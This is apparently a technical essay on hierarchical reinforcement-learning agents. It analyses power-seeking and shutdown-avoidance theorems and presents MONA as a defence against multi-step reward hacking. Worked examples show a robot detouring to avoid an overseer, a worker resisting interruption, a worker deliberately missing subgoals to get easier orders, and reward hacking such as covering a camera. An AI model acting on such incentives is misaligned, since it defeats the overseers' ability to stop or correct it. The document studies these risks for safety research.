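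| Terminal coding agent | none from the hierarchy | none from the hierarchy | not applicable |

For HiPER, the "whole episode" can extend past the turn limit. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues note that the released code bootstraps when an ALFWorld episode runs out of turns, so the return can still include estimated reward from after the cut-off. In WebShop, the return includes no reward from after the limit.

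### How far the small-model results carry over

HiPER, HiMAC and STAC have been tested only on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion and its successor *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion. The test tasks are also much shorter than the ones large systems handle. An ALFWorld episode lasts at most 50 turns, while Moonshot reports up to 4,000 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.6.

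Jin and colleagues point out that their 1.5-billion-parameter agent beat a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ALFWorld, by 89.9 to 82.5 per cent. But GiGPO, a flat method, also beat Claude with the same small model, scoring 86.7. Most of the difference therefore comes from training on the benchmark, and is little evidence of whether a hierarchy would help a stronger model.

The gains don't shrink consistently as models grow. HiMAC's lead over the best GiGPO score on ALFWorld fell from 3.2 points with the smaller model to 1.3 with the larger one. HiPER's lead fell from 8.6 points to 6.6, but GiGPO also had fewer failures with the larger model. HiPER eliminated 65 per cent of GiGPO's failures with the smaller model and 72 per cent with the larger one.

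Kimi K2.5 is better evidence that training a manager can work at large scale, but its comparison with a single agent doesn't separate the effects of training the orchestrator, running subagents in parallel and giving each its own context. Comparing the trained orchestrator with a prompted one, using the same subagents and computing budget, would isolate the effect of training.

Longer tasks could make a hierarchy more useful, but they could also make unstable subgoals more harmful. STAC's eight-turn threshold comes from dividing 50 turns by about 5.6, the average number of subgoals in a solved ALFWorld task. An agent that works for thousands of steps would need a different threshold, probably one that depends on the subgoal.

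## Judging how far the manager's incentives reach

A manager that covers a 1,000-step delivery in 100 decisions may also make it easier for the robot to prepare for that delivery. The preparations can be harmless, such as fetching a spare battery, or harmful, such as choosing a corridor where the overseer can't stop the robot. To predict these preparations, an engineer needs to know what the robot would benefit from controlling and how long before the reward that control is worth acquiring.

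### What an agent can gain by controlling

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for such gains with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a decision node for the agent's choice, a utility node for its reward, and other nodes for relevant facts about the environment. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the spare battery, the decision affects the reward in two ways:

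```
decision → battery charge → delivery → reward
decision → cost of the trip → reward
```

An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists if the agent's decision can change its reward by way of X. Formally, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

E[U] is the expected reward under the optimal policy. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, and U(X_d) is the reward if X took that value while nothing else changed.

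Suppose the robot is 100 steps from the door and γ = 0.99, so the reward for delivery is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The robot completes 60 per cent of its deliveries without a spare battery and 80 per cent with one, and the trip to fetch the battery reduces its return by 0.05. Fetching the battery is therefore worth 0.37 × 0.8 − 0.05, or about 0.25. If the robot made the trip but came back without a battery, its expected return would be 0.37 × 0.6 − 0.05, or about 0.17. The two values differ, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on its battery charge.

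Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The robot has no such incentive on the number of people in the corridor if it can't change that number, even though the number affects the delivery. It also has none on the tyre marks it leaves on the floor, because they don't affect its reward. The diagram does allow such an incentive on the overseer, because the choice of corridor affects whether the overseer stops the robot, and a stop affects the delivery.

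The same test can help designers find a remedy. A system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks can earn more by changing its users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward, though the system still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like.

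The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as that decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criteria. If the diagram has no path from the decision to an outcome, the agent can't cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise.

The diagrams don't measure how strong an incentive is. If the robot is 500 steps from the door, the extra 0.2 chance of delivery is worth 0.0013, far less than the robot loses by making the trip, so under the best policy it leaves the battery where it is. The incentive still exists under the definition, because having the battery without making the trip would raise the expected reward.

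The training span is the only one of the three horizons that can break the chain leading to a reward. If training ignores everything after step 500 and the delivery comes at step 1,000, the chain no longer ends in a reward. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 changes how much the control is worth but leaves the chain intact. Combining ten small choices into one option also leaves it intact, provided that some option still leads to the battery.

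### How early the battery is worth its cost

The trip reduces reward by 0.05 now and adds 0.2 to the chance of a later reward of 1, so it raises expected return if the later reward is weighted above 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. For a flat agent with γ = 0.99, a reward on step t has a weight of 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, which stays above 0.25 through step 138.

Ten-step options do not change this limit if discounting is per step, because the exponent is still the number of steps. If discounting is per decision, the exponent is the number of options, and the weight stays above 0.25 until the end of the 138th option, at step 1,380.

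| Agent | Latest reward that justifies the trip |
|---|---|
| Flat, γ = 0.99 | step 138 |
| Ten-step options, γ = 0.99 per step | step 138 |
| Ten-step options, γ = 0.99 per decision | step 1,380 |
| Thirty-step options, γ = 0.99 per decision | step 4,140 |
| Flat, γ = 0.999 | step 1,386 |
| Ten-step options, γ = 0.99 per decision, training ignores everything after step 500 | step 500 |

At the start of a 1,000-step delivery, the battery is worth 0.000009 to the flat agent with γ = 0.99 and 0.074 to the manager with per-decision discounting, and only the manager fetches it. The flat agent does pick up a battery if it is within 138 steps of the door, so an engineer who watches only the first half of each delivery would wrongly conclude that the flat agent has no incentive to fetch batteries.

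The limit is roughly the discount horizon multiplied by the natural logarithm of the benefit divided by the cost. The benefit is 0.2 and the cost is 0.05, so the logarithm of their ratio is 1.39. A tenfold increase in the reward raises the flat agent's limit from 138 steps to only about 370, whereas a tenfold increase in the discount horizon raises it to almost 1,400.

The only drawback of the charging stop in the opening example was delay, so the distance to the door didn't affect the choice. A short discount horizon therefore discourages preparations that sacrifice reward now, but a preparation that takes only a little time can be worthwhile at any distance. Per-decision discounting reduces the penalty for delay further. A single "charge" option multiplies the manager's later reward by 0.99 only once, even if it lasts 500 steps, so raising the chance of delivery from 80 to 100 per cent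 justifies a stop of any length within the training span.

The arithmetic is the same whatever the robot's purpose. If it gives up the 0.05 to take a detour around the overseer, and the 0.2 is the resulting drop in its chance of being stopped for good, the limits don't change.

A long training span matters even when γ = 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a coffee-fetching robot. Survival helps the robot only until the coffee arrives, while a broader goal can give an agent reasons to survive and gather resources for much longer.

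### Three effects of hierarchy

When a hierarchical robot fetches the battery and a flat one doesn't, the hierarchy may have changed the objective. The engineer can check by scoring both behaviours with the flat agent's return. In the 1,000-step delivery with γ = 0.99 and per-decision discounting, fetching the battery lowers that return by almost 0.05. The manager learns to fetch it anyway, because the hierarchy has changed the objective.

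A hierarchy can also help an agent learn to do something that was already worthwhile. Suppose a flat agent has γ = 0.999, and a manager with ten-step options applies the same γ at every step. For both, the battery is worth 0.074 at the start of the route, a net gain of 0.024, so fetching it raises the flat agent's return too. But if every update's target is 0.0001 too high, the flat agent's error there is about 0.063, more than twice the gain. The manager's error is about 0.006, because its estimates pass through 100 updates instead of 1,000. If the errors favour leaving the battery behind, the flat agent can make the wrong choice while the manager makes the right one.

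Testing only the flat agent would not reveal this incentive. In the internal RL experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, learning to choose long-lasting codes succeeded where ordinary fine-tuning failed, even though both used the same undiscounted reward. Those experiments studied task completion and did not cover resources or interruptions. But a learning method that can credit a useful early action for a later reward will do so whether or not the engineer wanted that action.

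The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a hierarchy can remove the useful act from the manager's choices. If the battery is on a shelf four steps from the start and every option moves the robot ten steps, the robot never stops at the shelf, even though having the battery would still help it meet its objective. The causal diagram therefore has no arrow from the manager's decision to the battery charge.

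This restriction is easy to undo by accident. An engineer might add single actions to the list of options to shorten the route, but this also lets the robot stop at the shelf. Letting the manager interrupt an option after four steps has the same effect. A language model that writes its own subgoals has no fixed list to restrict, so the limit has to come from the tools its workers can use. For example, a manager that can act only through subagents with read-only access can't change a file, whatever subgoal it writes.

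Several of these effects can occur together. A manager with per-decision discounting and no way to reach the shelf behaves like a flat agent with no incentive to fetch the battery. Once someone adds an option that reaches the shelf, the manager starts fetching batteries for deliveries more than 1,000 steps away. An engineer should therefore check the discounting even if the current options seem harmless.

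### POWER and the theorems about it

The battery calculation requires a known reward. For an agent whose reward is uncertain or might change, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is across many possible rewards. They call this measure POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the best possible return from state s for a given reward function, and E averages over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The factor in front converts the rest into an average reward per step.

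If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of one state. A robot that can stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

POWER can also depend on γ. Suppose the robot can visit the other place but has to come straight back. Its POWER is then close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because only the next step matters. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, since the robot can collect the other place's reward only every second step.

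The theorems compare states or actions over "most" reward functions, using "most" in a technical sense. Any reward function can be changed by reassigning its rewards to different states. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever the starting reward function, the action is better than the alternative under at least as many of these reassignments as it is worse.

| Result | Discount factor | Main condition |
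|---|---|---|
| A state with more options has at least as much POWER, for most reward functions | any γ from 0 to 1 | its possible futures must include a relabelled copy of the other state's futures, matching step by step |
| Keeping more options open is optimal, for most reward functions | any γ from 0 to 1 | the same kind of copy, and no other way into the states that either action leads to |
| An agent tends not to end up in any one particular state forever, and so tends to avoid shutdown | γ = 1, with average reward over an endless run | there must be other places where the agent could end up |

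All three results assume a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally and can see the full state. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

The step-by-step match is a demanding condition. Suppose the robot can switch off now or drive 100 steps to a hall with nine bays and stay in any one of them. The off state and the bays have random rewards between 0 and 1, and the corridor has none. The best bay's reward averages 0.9, so driving on is optimal for a fraction 0.9 × γ¹⁰⁰ of reward functions. If the manager instead discounts once per ten-step option, and also counts time spent off in ten-step decisions, the exponent falls from 100 to 10.

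| Agent | Share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| Flat, γ = 0.99 | 33% |
| Ten-step options, γ = 0.99 per step | 33% |
| Ten-step options, γ = 0.99 per decision | 81% |
| Flat, γ = 0.999 | 81% |
| Average reward, γ = 1 | 90% |

At γ = 0.99, two thirds of reward functions favour switching off, even though the flat robot can reach more places if it stays on. The results that hold for every γ don't apply because the off state is one step away and the bays are 100 steps away. The result for average reward does apply, since a delay of 100 steps doesn't change the average over an endless run.

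Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, but that isn't enough to meet the conditions of the shutdown result, which assumes an endless run. If an episode is limited to 50 turns, the route to a better final state might use up most of them.

An action that leads to higher POWER isn't always better for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

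### How POWER shifts in a maze

In experiments with gridworld mazes, the discount factor affects an agent's POWER even when the layout stays the same. At γ = 0.01, POWER is high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Two junctions with the same number of exits have about the same POWER, even if one is near the edge and the other near the middle.

At γ = 0.99, the central junction has more POWER than the outer one. In one maze, the central junction is at most seven steps from any cell, while the outer junction is at least ten steps from the far corner. POWER is highest in a few central cells rather than at junctions all over the maze, as it is at low γ. In calculations for discount factors between 0.01 and 0.99, the pattern shifts as γ rises, and the same contrast between near-sighted and far-sighted agents appears in a maze of 220 cells.

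These experiments changed the discount horizon of agents with ideal policies, but didn't change the length of their options or involve any difficulty in learning. By the arithmetic of the battery example, per-step discounting should leave the pattern much the same if the manager keeps single moves alongside its options. Per-decision discounting should shift it further towards the centre. Several agents with long horizons might compete for those few central cells if they shared a maze, but experiments with one agent can't show whether they would.

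### How much the theorems predict

Turner has since come to see the focus on optimal policies as misleading. A trained network doesn't necessarily adopt its reward as a goal. In Turner's later view, reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. The same objection applies to the battery calculation, because it shows which behaviour earns more return, not what goal, if any, the agent will learn. A network trained with a 100-step discount horizon could learn a goal that extends beyond 100 steps, or habits that involve no goal.

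Later theorems drop some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers a range of decision rules, from random to optimal. It requires a rule to be retargetable, meaning that someone can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing its settings. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) extended the results to agents that learn their own goals, represented inside the network. These extensions address the objection that real agents are never optimal, but they don't establish that a goal learnt in training has the same horizon as the training reward.

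A related objection is that a network trained from scratch may settle on a simple behaviour that earns some reward and never learn to plan. This is a good reason to doubt predictions about a flat agent on a 1,000-step task, but a weaker one for a hierarchical agent, because the hierarchy is meant to make long plans easier to learn.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some things are useful for many goals but argues that this endangers humanity only if many agents would pursue those things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. A theorem about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent would give up everything else to do so.

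In the battery example, extending the discount horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the most reward the robot would give up to prepare at the start of the route from 0.000009 to 0.074. No extension can raise it above 0.2, which is all the battery adds. A longer horizon therefore makes the robot prepare earlier, but never makes the preparation worth more than the reward it protects. If the reward includes a large enough penalty for obstructing people, the robot won't obstruct them at any horizon. The danger is greater if the designer leaves that penalty out, because nothing offsets what the robot gains by obstructing them.

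Thorstad's other main objection is to counting reward functions. His example replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more places to stay than the rest of the environment, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions would favour entering it. Either Dreamland is an easy way to divert agents from the rest of the environment, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states alike. In the second case, the number of states is little evidence of whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

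This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the number of states alone, since a modeller can often split one state into many or merge many into one. Thorstad adds that an agent follows its actual values, not rearranged versions of them. If it values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will switch off, even if most reassignments of those values would make it stay on. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad similarly argues that designers choose rewards deliberately rather than at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't favour seeking power.

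An engineer who knows the reward can avoid the dispute by doing the battery calculation directly. The counting argument is more relevant when nobody knows what goal the agent has learnt, but even then, anyone using it must justify treating the possible goals as roughly equally likely.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. Using decision trees with a utility for each final outcome, Tarsney shows that power is useful for most goals under several definitions. But none of these definitions can rank every pair of options. For example, a robot might have to choose between two gambles:

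- a guaranteed choice of two rooms
- an even chance of a choice of ten rooms, and otherwise one room with no choice.

If each room has a 90 per cent chance of suiting the robot's goal, the first gamble succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. If each room has only a 10 per cent chance, they succeed 19 and 38 per cent of the time. An engineer has to know something about the goal to say which gamble gives the robot more power.

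Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may often be a poor guide to what an agent will do. It is a better guide when the agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because gaining it is the better option for nearly any goal. A delivery robot has no such chance, so its reward and available options are a better guide to its behavior than a general theory of power. Tarsney's decision trees have no discount factor, so they apply once the agent's preferences over outcomes are fixed. If a hierarchy changes how the agent values delayed outcomes, it changes those preferences before the theory applies.

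### A test for language-model agents

The comparisons of HiPER, HiMAC and STAC measured how well agents completed tasks, not how often they gathered extra resources or avoided interruption, so the results don't show how subgoals that last several turns affect these behaviours. An experiment that varied only temporal abstraction would need to give every agent the same model, tools, reward and turn limit.

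HiPER's format is convenient for this. Both agents would write a subgoal and an action on every turn, but only one could keep its subgoal for several turns, while the other would have to write a new one each time. Both agents need the format because adding it to PPO raised PPO's success rate by 13 points without training a separate manager. The experimenter should also turn off the penalty for keeping a subgoal, because the penalty would give the two agents different objectives.

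With γ = 1 for both, discounting can't explain any difference between them. Early in each episode, the agent can give up 0.05 of reward to get an access code that raises its chance of success by 0.2. The code becomes useful after 10 turns in some episodes and 40 in others. Getting it raises expected return at either delay, so an agent that gets it only when the delay is shorter has failed to learn something its objective favours. If longer subgoals lead the agent to get the code at both delays, the hierarchy has made an existing incentive easier to learn.

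Some agents might buy the code out of habit, or because access codes are linked with getting things done in their training text. Experimenters could test for this by also offering a code that costs the same but opens nothing. An agent that buys both equally often isn't responding to the later reward.

To test interruption, the experimenter could replace the code with a choice between two workspaces. In one, a simulated overseer pauses some runs and never resumes them. In the other, no pauses occur, but entering carries a penalty of 0.05. A control version would let every paused run resume with no loss of turns or reward. If the agent accepts the penalty to avoid the overseer only when pauses reduce its chance of success, it is probably protecting that chance. If it accepts the penalty equally often in both versions, the cause is more likely something it learnt before the experiment.

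## Judging what a worker gains from acting beyond its subgoal

HIRO's worker earns reward only for getting close to its current subgoal, but it can still have a reason to affect what happens later. It learns from a value estimate that can include reward from subgoals the manager hasn't set yet. Whether the estimate includes that reward depends on the training target for the last step of each subgoal.

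### Two rules for the last step

A truncated value estimate stops when the subgoal ends. On the last step, the worker's target is just its reward, r. A continued estimate also adds the value of what follows:

r + γQ(s′, g′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, g′ is the subgoal in force there, and a′ is the worker's next action. Nachum and colleagues (2019) give this target. On most steps g′ is the worker's current subgoal, but on the last step it is the manager's next choice, so the worker can gain by influencing that choice.

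Suppose the delivery robot is one metre from its subgoal with one step left. It moves at most one metre per step, and its reward after each step is minus the remaining distance to the subgoal. If it arrives, the manager sets the next subgoal 10 metres ahead. If it stops short, the manager treats this as a sign of an obstacle and sets the next subgoal 3 metres ahead. The second subgoal also lasts ten steps, and then the episode ends.

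At γ = 0.99, the best possible return is −43.8 for the 10-metre subgoal and −2.99 for the 3-metre one. The targets for the last step of the first subgoal are:

| Rule | Drive the last metre | Stop short |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0 | −1 |
| Continued | 0 + 0.99 × (−43.8) = −43.4 | −1 + 0.99 × (−2.99) = −4.0 |

The worker reaches its subgoal when trained with the truncated estimate, but it learns to miss the subgoal on purpose when trained with the continued one, because the next subgoal will be easier.

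A worker's return can include rewards from later subgoals. If subgoals last ten steps and the task goes on indefinitely, then at γ = 0.99 the current subgoal accounts for only about 10 per cent of the total weight in that return, and later subgoals account for the other 90 per cent. The worker is still not rewarded for the delivery itself, but it can gain from anything that makes later subgoals easier to achieve, including a full battery.

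The worker can learn to steer the manager only if it can predict how the manager will respond. In HIRO's navigation tasks, the ant's observation includes the current time step and the target's location, so the worker can tell when a new subgoal is due and roughly where the manager is directing it. The gain may not last, though, because the manager learns from the task's reward. If short subgoals slow the delivery, the manager should eventually stop setting them after a miss.

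Nachum and colleagues also tested a version of HIRO in which the worker couldn't have learnt to steer the manager. They trained the worker for 2 million steps on randomly drawn subgoals, then froze it and trained only the manager. This worker can still gain by ending each subgoal in a position from which most others are easy to reach, such as upright and away from walls. Freezing the worker hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages, but helped on a simpler task, collecting apples and avoiding bombs.

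Truncation can also do harm, because a worker that ignores everything after the boundary may lunge at the subgoal and land badly, as the hopping robot did when its learner treated the time limit as final. HIRO's navigation episodes continue after a fall, so the manager would have to set its next subgoal for an ant lying on its back. A worker whose estimate continues past the boundary has a reason to reach the subgoal upright.

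### What HIRO and HAC do at the boundary

The HIRO paper is ambiguous about which rule it uses. Its equation for the worker's target contains the subgoal at the next step, which at a boundary would be the manager's new choice. But its description of the stored records says that the next subgoal is

s + g − s′

where s is the state before the step and g is the change the manager asked for. This is the old target, measured from the robot's new position. If the program stores it at every step, the value estimate runs past the boundary but assumes that the old subgoal stays in force.

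In the example, this third rule gives 0 for driving the last metre and −1 for stopping short, the same as truncation. The worker has no incentive to influence the manager's next choice, because that choice never enters the worker's target. It still has an incentive to end up where it could stay close to the old subgoal, even though the manager is about to replace that subgoal.

The 2019 study defines the subgoal as the current one, updated every c steps, which supports the continued reading. An engineer can settle the question for a particular program by checking its stored records for steps 10, 20 and 30. If the next subgoal recorded there is the manager's new choice, the worker can gain by steering that choice.

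HAC is clearer. In Levy and colleagues' algorithm, each of the worker's records contains a single subgoal and its own discount factor, which is 0 if the step reached the subgoal and γ if it didn't. Reaching the subgoal therefore ends the value estimate. If the worker runs out of attempts first, the estimate continues, but still for the old subgoal. Either way, the worker's estimate includes no value from the next subgoal. The 2019 study uses one equation for both HIRO and HAC, so anyone relying on that equation alone would get HAC's boundary wrong.

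The same study includes an agent that uses options instead of subgoals, and its lower level has much broader incentives. Each option learns from the task's reward and bootstraps from its own value at the next step, as if it would stay in control. Although the manager may replace the option after ten steps, the option's training target includes task reward from well beyond that point.

### Harm that a bounded worker can do

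A truncated estimate removes any gain from later subgoals, but it also removes any reason to avoid damage that appears later. Suppose a stack of boxes stands beside the robot's route. Pushing through it gets the robot to its subgoal in 5 steps, and going round takes 7. Pushing through also leaves boxes across the corridor, so the next subgoal takes 9 steps instead of 5. If every step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the costs are:

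| Route | Cost to a worker with a truncated estimate | Cost to a worker with a continued estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Push through the boxes | 5 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Go round | 7 | 7 + 5 = 12 |

The bounded worker pushes through the boxes, while the other worker goes round them only because they would slow it down. If the boxes blocked a fire exit instead of slowing that worker down, both workers would push through.

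One of HIRO's test tasks has a similar trap. A movable block stands between the ant and its target, and an ant that walks forward pushes the block until it closes off the route. To succeed, the ant has to go round to the left and push the block aside. A worker told to go straight ahead can earn good rewards while ruining the task. The manager has to learn not to give that order, and HIRO's high success rate on this task suggests that it usually did.

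Learning from the task's reward would not protect people in the same way. A manager learns to avoid a blocked route because the block lowers its return, but a blocked fire exit may never affect the delivery.

A bounded worker can also have a reason to resist interruption while its subgoal is in force. Suppose the subgoal is 10 metres away and the overseer stops the robot after three steps. Without the stop, the worker's rewards add up to −45 before discounting. The effect of the stop depends on how training records it:

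| What training records after the stop | Worker's total |
|---|---|
| Seven more steps with the robot standing still | −73 |
| Nothing, with no later value added | −24 |

The worker does better by avoiding the overseer in the first case and by getting itself stopped in the second, because stopping ends the penalties for distance early. If the reward is 1 for reaching the subgoal and 0 otherwise, a stop that prevents arrival can only lower the worker's return, so the worker always has an incentive to avoid it.

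The worker controls the motors, so it can act on an incentive to avoid interruption even if the manager has no reason to evade anyone. The worker's bounded horizon limits this incentive to interruptions that would take effect before the subgoal ends. That limit is reassuring only when subgoals are short, because a 500-step subgoal leaves 500 steps in which an interruption matters to the worker, compared with ten for a ten-step subgoal.

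The bound also weakens if an engineer trains several workers and keeps the one whose robot delivers the most parcels. Later results then influence which worker the engineer keeps, as they did for Krueger and colleagues' learners.

### Goals held as means

Some alignment researchers argue that an agent pursuing a subgoal as a means to a larger goal should have an implicit reason not to spoil the other things the larger goal needs. A person who wants only to bake a cake has no reason to mind if the oven melts afterwards. But when that person goes out to buy cocoa for the cake, they have a reason not to break the eggs on the way, because the cake needs those too.

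A restaurant puts broader constraints on how a chef bakes a cake. A chef who bakes it to help the business doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so they have reason to protect ingredients and tools that many dishes use. They also share the kitchen with other chefs, so it helps to be predictable and to put the leftover eggs where colleagues will look for them. Clean plates and free counter space are useful for almost any dish, so a chef who cares about the restaurant leaves some for the others instead of taking them all, as a chef who cared only about this cake might.

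Under the proposal, an AI system may not need a final goal at all. If many different goals call for the same constraints, an agent could follow those constraints without knowing what anyone ultimately wants. It would avoid using up widely useful resources, make its actions easy to understand, and not interfere with people's plans. The proposal's supporters hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning that people could correct it or shut it down without resistance.

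One critic replies that the chefs in the restaurant example cooperate because they all want the restaurant to do well, and that they would cooperate whether or not each dish was a means to an end. The example gives them no reason to consider a taxi driver in another city. An agent that pursued only widely useful things might turn everything it could reach into batteries, computers and robots, leaving nothing for anyone with different aims.

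The defence is that the constraints would forbid an agent from seizing all the batteries, because that would interfere with a great many other goals. The agent could build batteries only in ways that left them available to others. This answers the objection if the constraints cover outsiders' goals, but nothing in the restaurant example implies that they would. Chefs protect one another's work because it contributes to something they already want, so extending the same protection to strangers is a further design choice.

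Fixed constraints also have practical problems. A restaurant may have to close for a month to enlarge its kitchen, which stops every chef from cooking but helps the business. A rule against disrupting other subgoals would forbid this. An agent can check whether a disruption is worthwhile if it has a final goal, or ask if it has an overseer. An agent with neither may have to choose between doing almost nothing and finding a way around its own rules.

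### Does the worker hold its subgoal as a means?

The argument applies to the delivery robot only if the worker's training connects the subgoal to its purpose. With a truncated estimate, it doesn't, because the worker's objective contains only reaching the subgoal. The worker is then like the baker who wants only the cake. The subgoal is a means only for the manager, whose own return falls when the worker blocks the corridor. But HIRO's manager can convey this to the worker only through its choice of subgoals, and a target position can't also specify that the worker should avoid knocking over the boxes.

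If a worker's value estimate continues past the end of its current subgoal, the worker avoids damage that would make its later subgoals harder. This resembles the restraint of an agent that pursues a subgoal for the sake of a larger task. But the worker values later subgoals for the reward it gets from them, so it would also stop a metre short of its current target if that led to an easier next subgoal, even when stopping short hurt the larger task.

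HiPER's worker comes closer, because on the last turn of a subgoal its target includes the manager's estimate of future task reward. The worker then gains from leaving the corridor clear exactly when doing so helps the task. This is the restraint towards a shared purpose that the critic describes, but it doesn't help people whose interests the task's reward leaves out.

An engineer can test a trained worker with the boxes. Three versions of the corridor are enough, all with the same subgoal and the same choice of routes:

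| What the fallen boxes block | Worker treats its subgoal as an end | Worker protects its own later subgoals | Worker treats its subgoal as a means to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters later | pushes through | pushes through | pushes through |
| The route to the next subgoal, on a run where the delivery is already complete | pushes through | goes round | pushes through |
| The delivery door, on a run where the worker's remaining subgoals are all elsewhere | pushes through | pushes through | goes round |

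In the third version, a second robot would bring the parcel to the door, and the engineer would count that delivery in the task's reward. The worker needs to have practised all three situations and be able to observe which one it is in, or its failure to go round could be due to ignorance. A worker that goes round every time may have learnt a habit of avoiding boxes, which is useful but is little evidence of how it values its subgoal.

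Changing the subgoal halfway is a less informative test. A worker like HIRO's takes the current subgoal as an input, so it heads for the new one as soon as the manager switches, even if it has learnt to influence the manager before the switch, as in the example where it stopped short.

### Agents made of agents

A worker that misses its target to get easier orders conflicts with the system it belongs to. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such conflicts. Kulveit considers any "superagent" composed of smaller agents, such as a company and its departments, where attributing goals and beliefs to both layers helps predict their behaviour.

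A good theory would describe every layer with the same kind of mathematical object. A model in which individuals vote and the result is a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory would also have to represent one layer's goals for another, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees, and cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. Kulveit compares the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about strategy but had no common mathematics for it.

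In these terms, the superagent is the whole robot, and the manager is one of its parts. A superagent also doesn't have to be more powerful than its members, so being at the top of a hierarchy in this sense doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit's example of a weaker superagent is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency of its own but much less than the students in it.

One reader objected that the important question is still whether the agents at the top have the right goals. This is largely right for a two-level robot, because the manager decides where the robot goes, and a worker that follows orders perfectly will carry out harmful ones. The same reader doubted that the parts of a mind, human or artificial, behave enough like agents for the comparison to be useful. We don't need a theory of agency to understand a bounded worker with ten-step subgoals, for example, because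 its training target already determines what it can gain.

The manager's goal isn't enough to predict what the robot will do. In the box example, the manager's goal could include both prompt delivery and an undamaged building, and the worker would still push through. The manager can prevent this only if it detects the damage and has a subgoal that avoids it. If the worker's estimate continues past the subgoal boundary, the worker can also influence which subgoals the manager sets. An engineer could find both problems without a general theory by checking the worker's target at that boundary, but would miss them by inspecting only the top level.

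## Limiting how far the incentives reach

Even if the worker's value estimate is bounded, the manager can still plan for the whole delivery. An engineer could limit the manager too by setting its discount factor to 0, but then the robot would have no incentive to set off, because the reward is 1,000 steps away. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), an overseer solves this problem by telling the agent which early choices are useful.

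### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. The hacking is multi-step if it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately, such as covering a camera and then doing what the camera would have prevented.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the learner's own estimate of later reward. MONA drops that estimate and favours the action with the highest

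r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Training never passes later rewards or approvals back to earlier actions.

Theorem 3.1 states the result in terms of instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive on a variable when a chain of arrows in a causal diagram leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. When a MONA agent acts, it has this incentive on the state its action directly affects and on the immediate reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has it on later states and rewards too. The proof relies on MONA's objective for an action including no later rewards, so although the action still influences later states, no chain leads through them to the objective.

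The agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear.

Short-sighted training doesn't reduce performance if the overseer's forecasts are good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer's approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy. If the approval instead equals the later reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers forecast less well, and a MONA agent would struggle to learn anything like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that looked like a blunder to top players. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and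 meant it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

### Three experiments

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. The two language-model tasks had two steps each. Both methods received the same feedback at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed the second step's reward back to the first.

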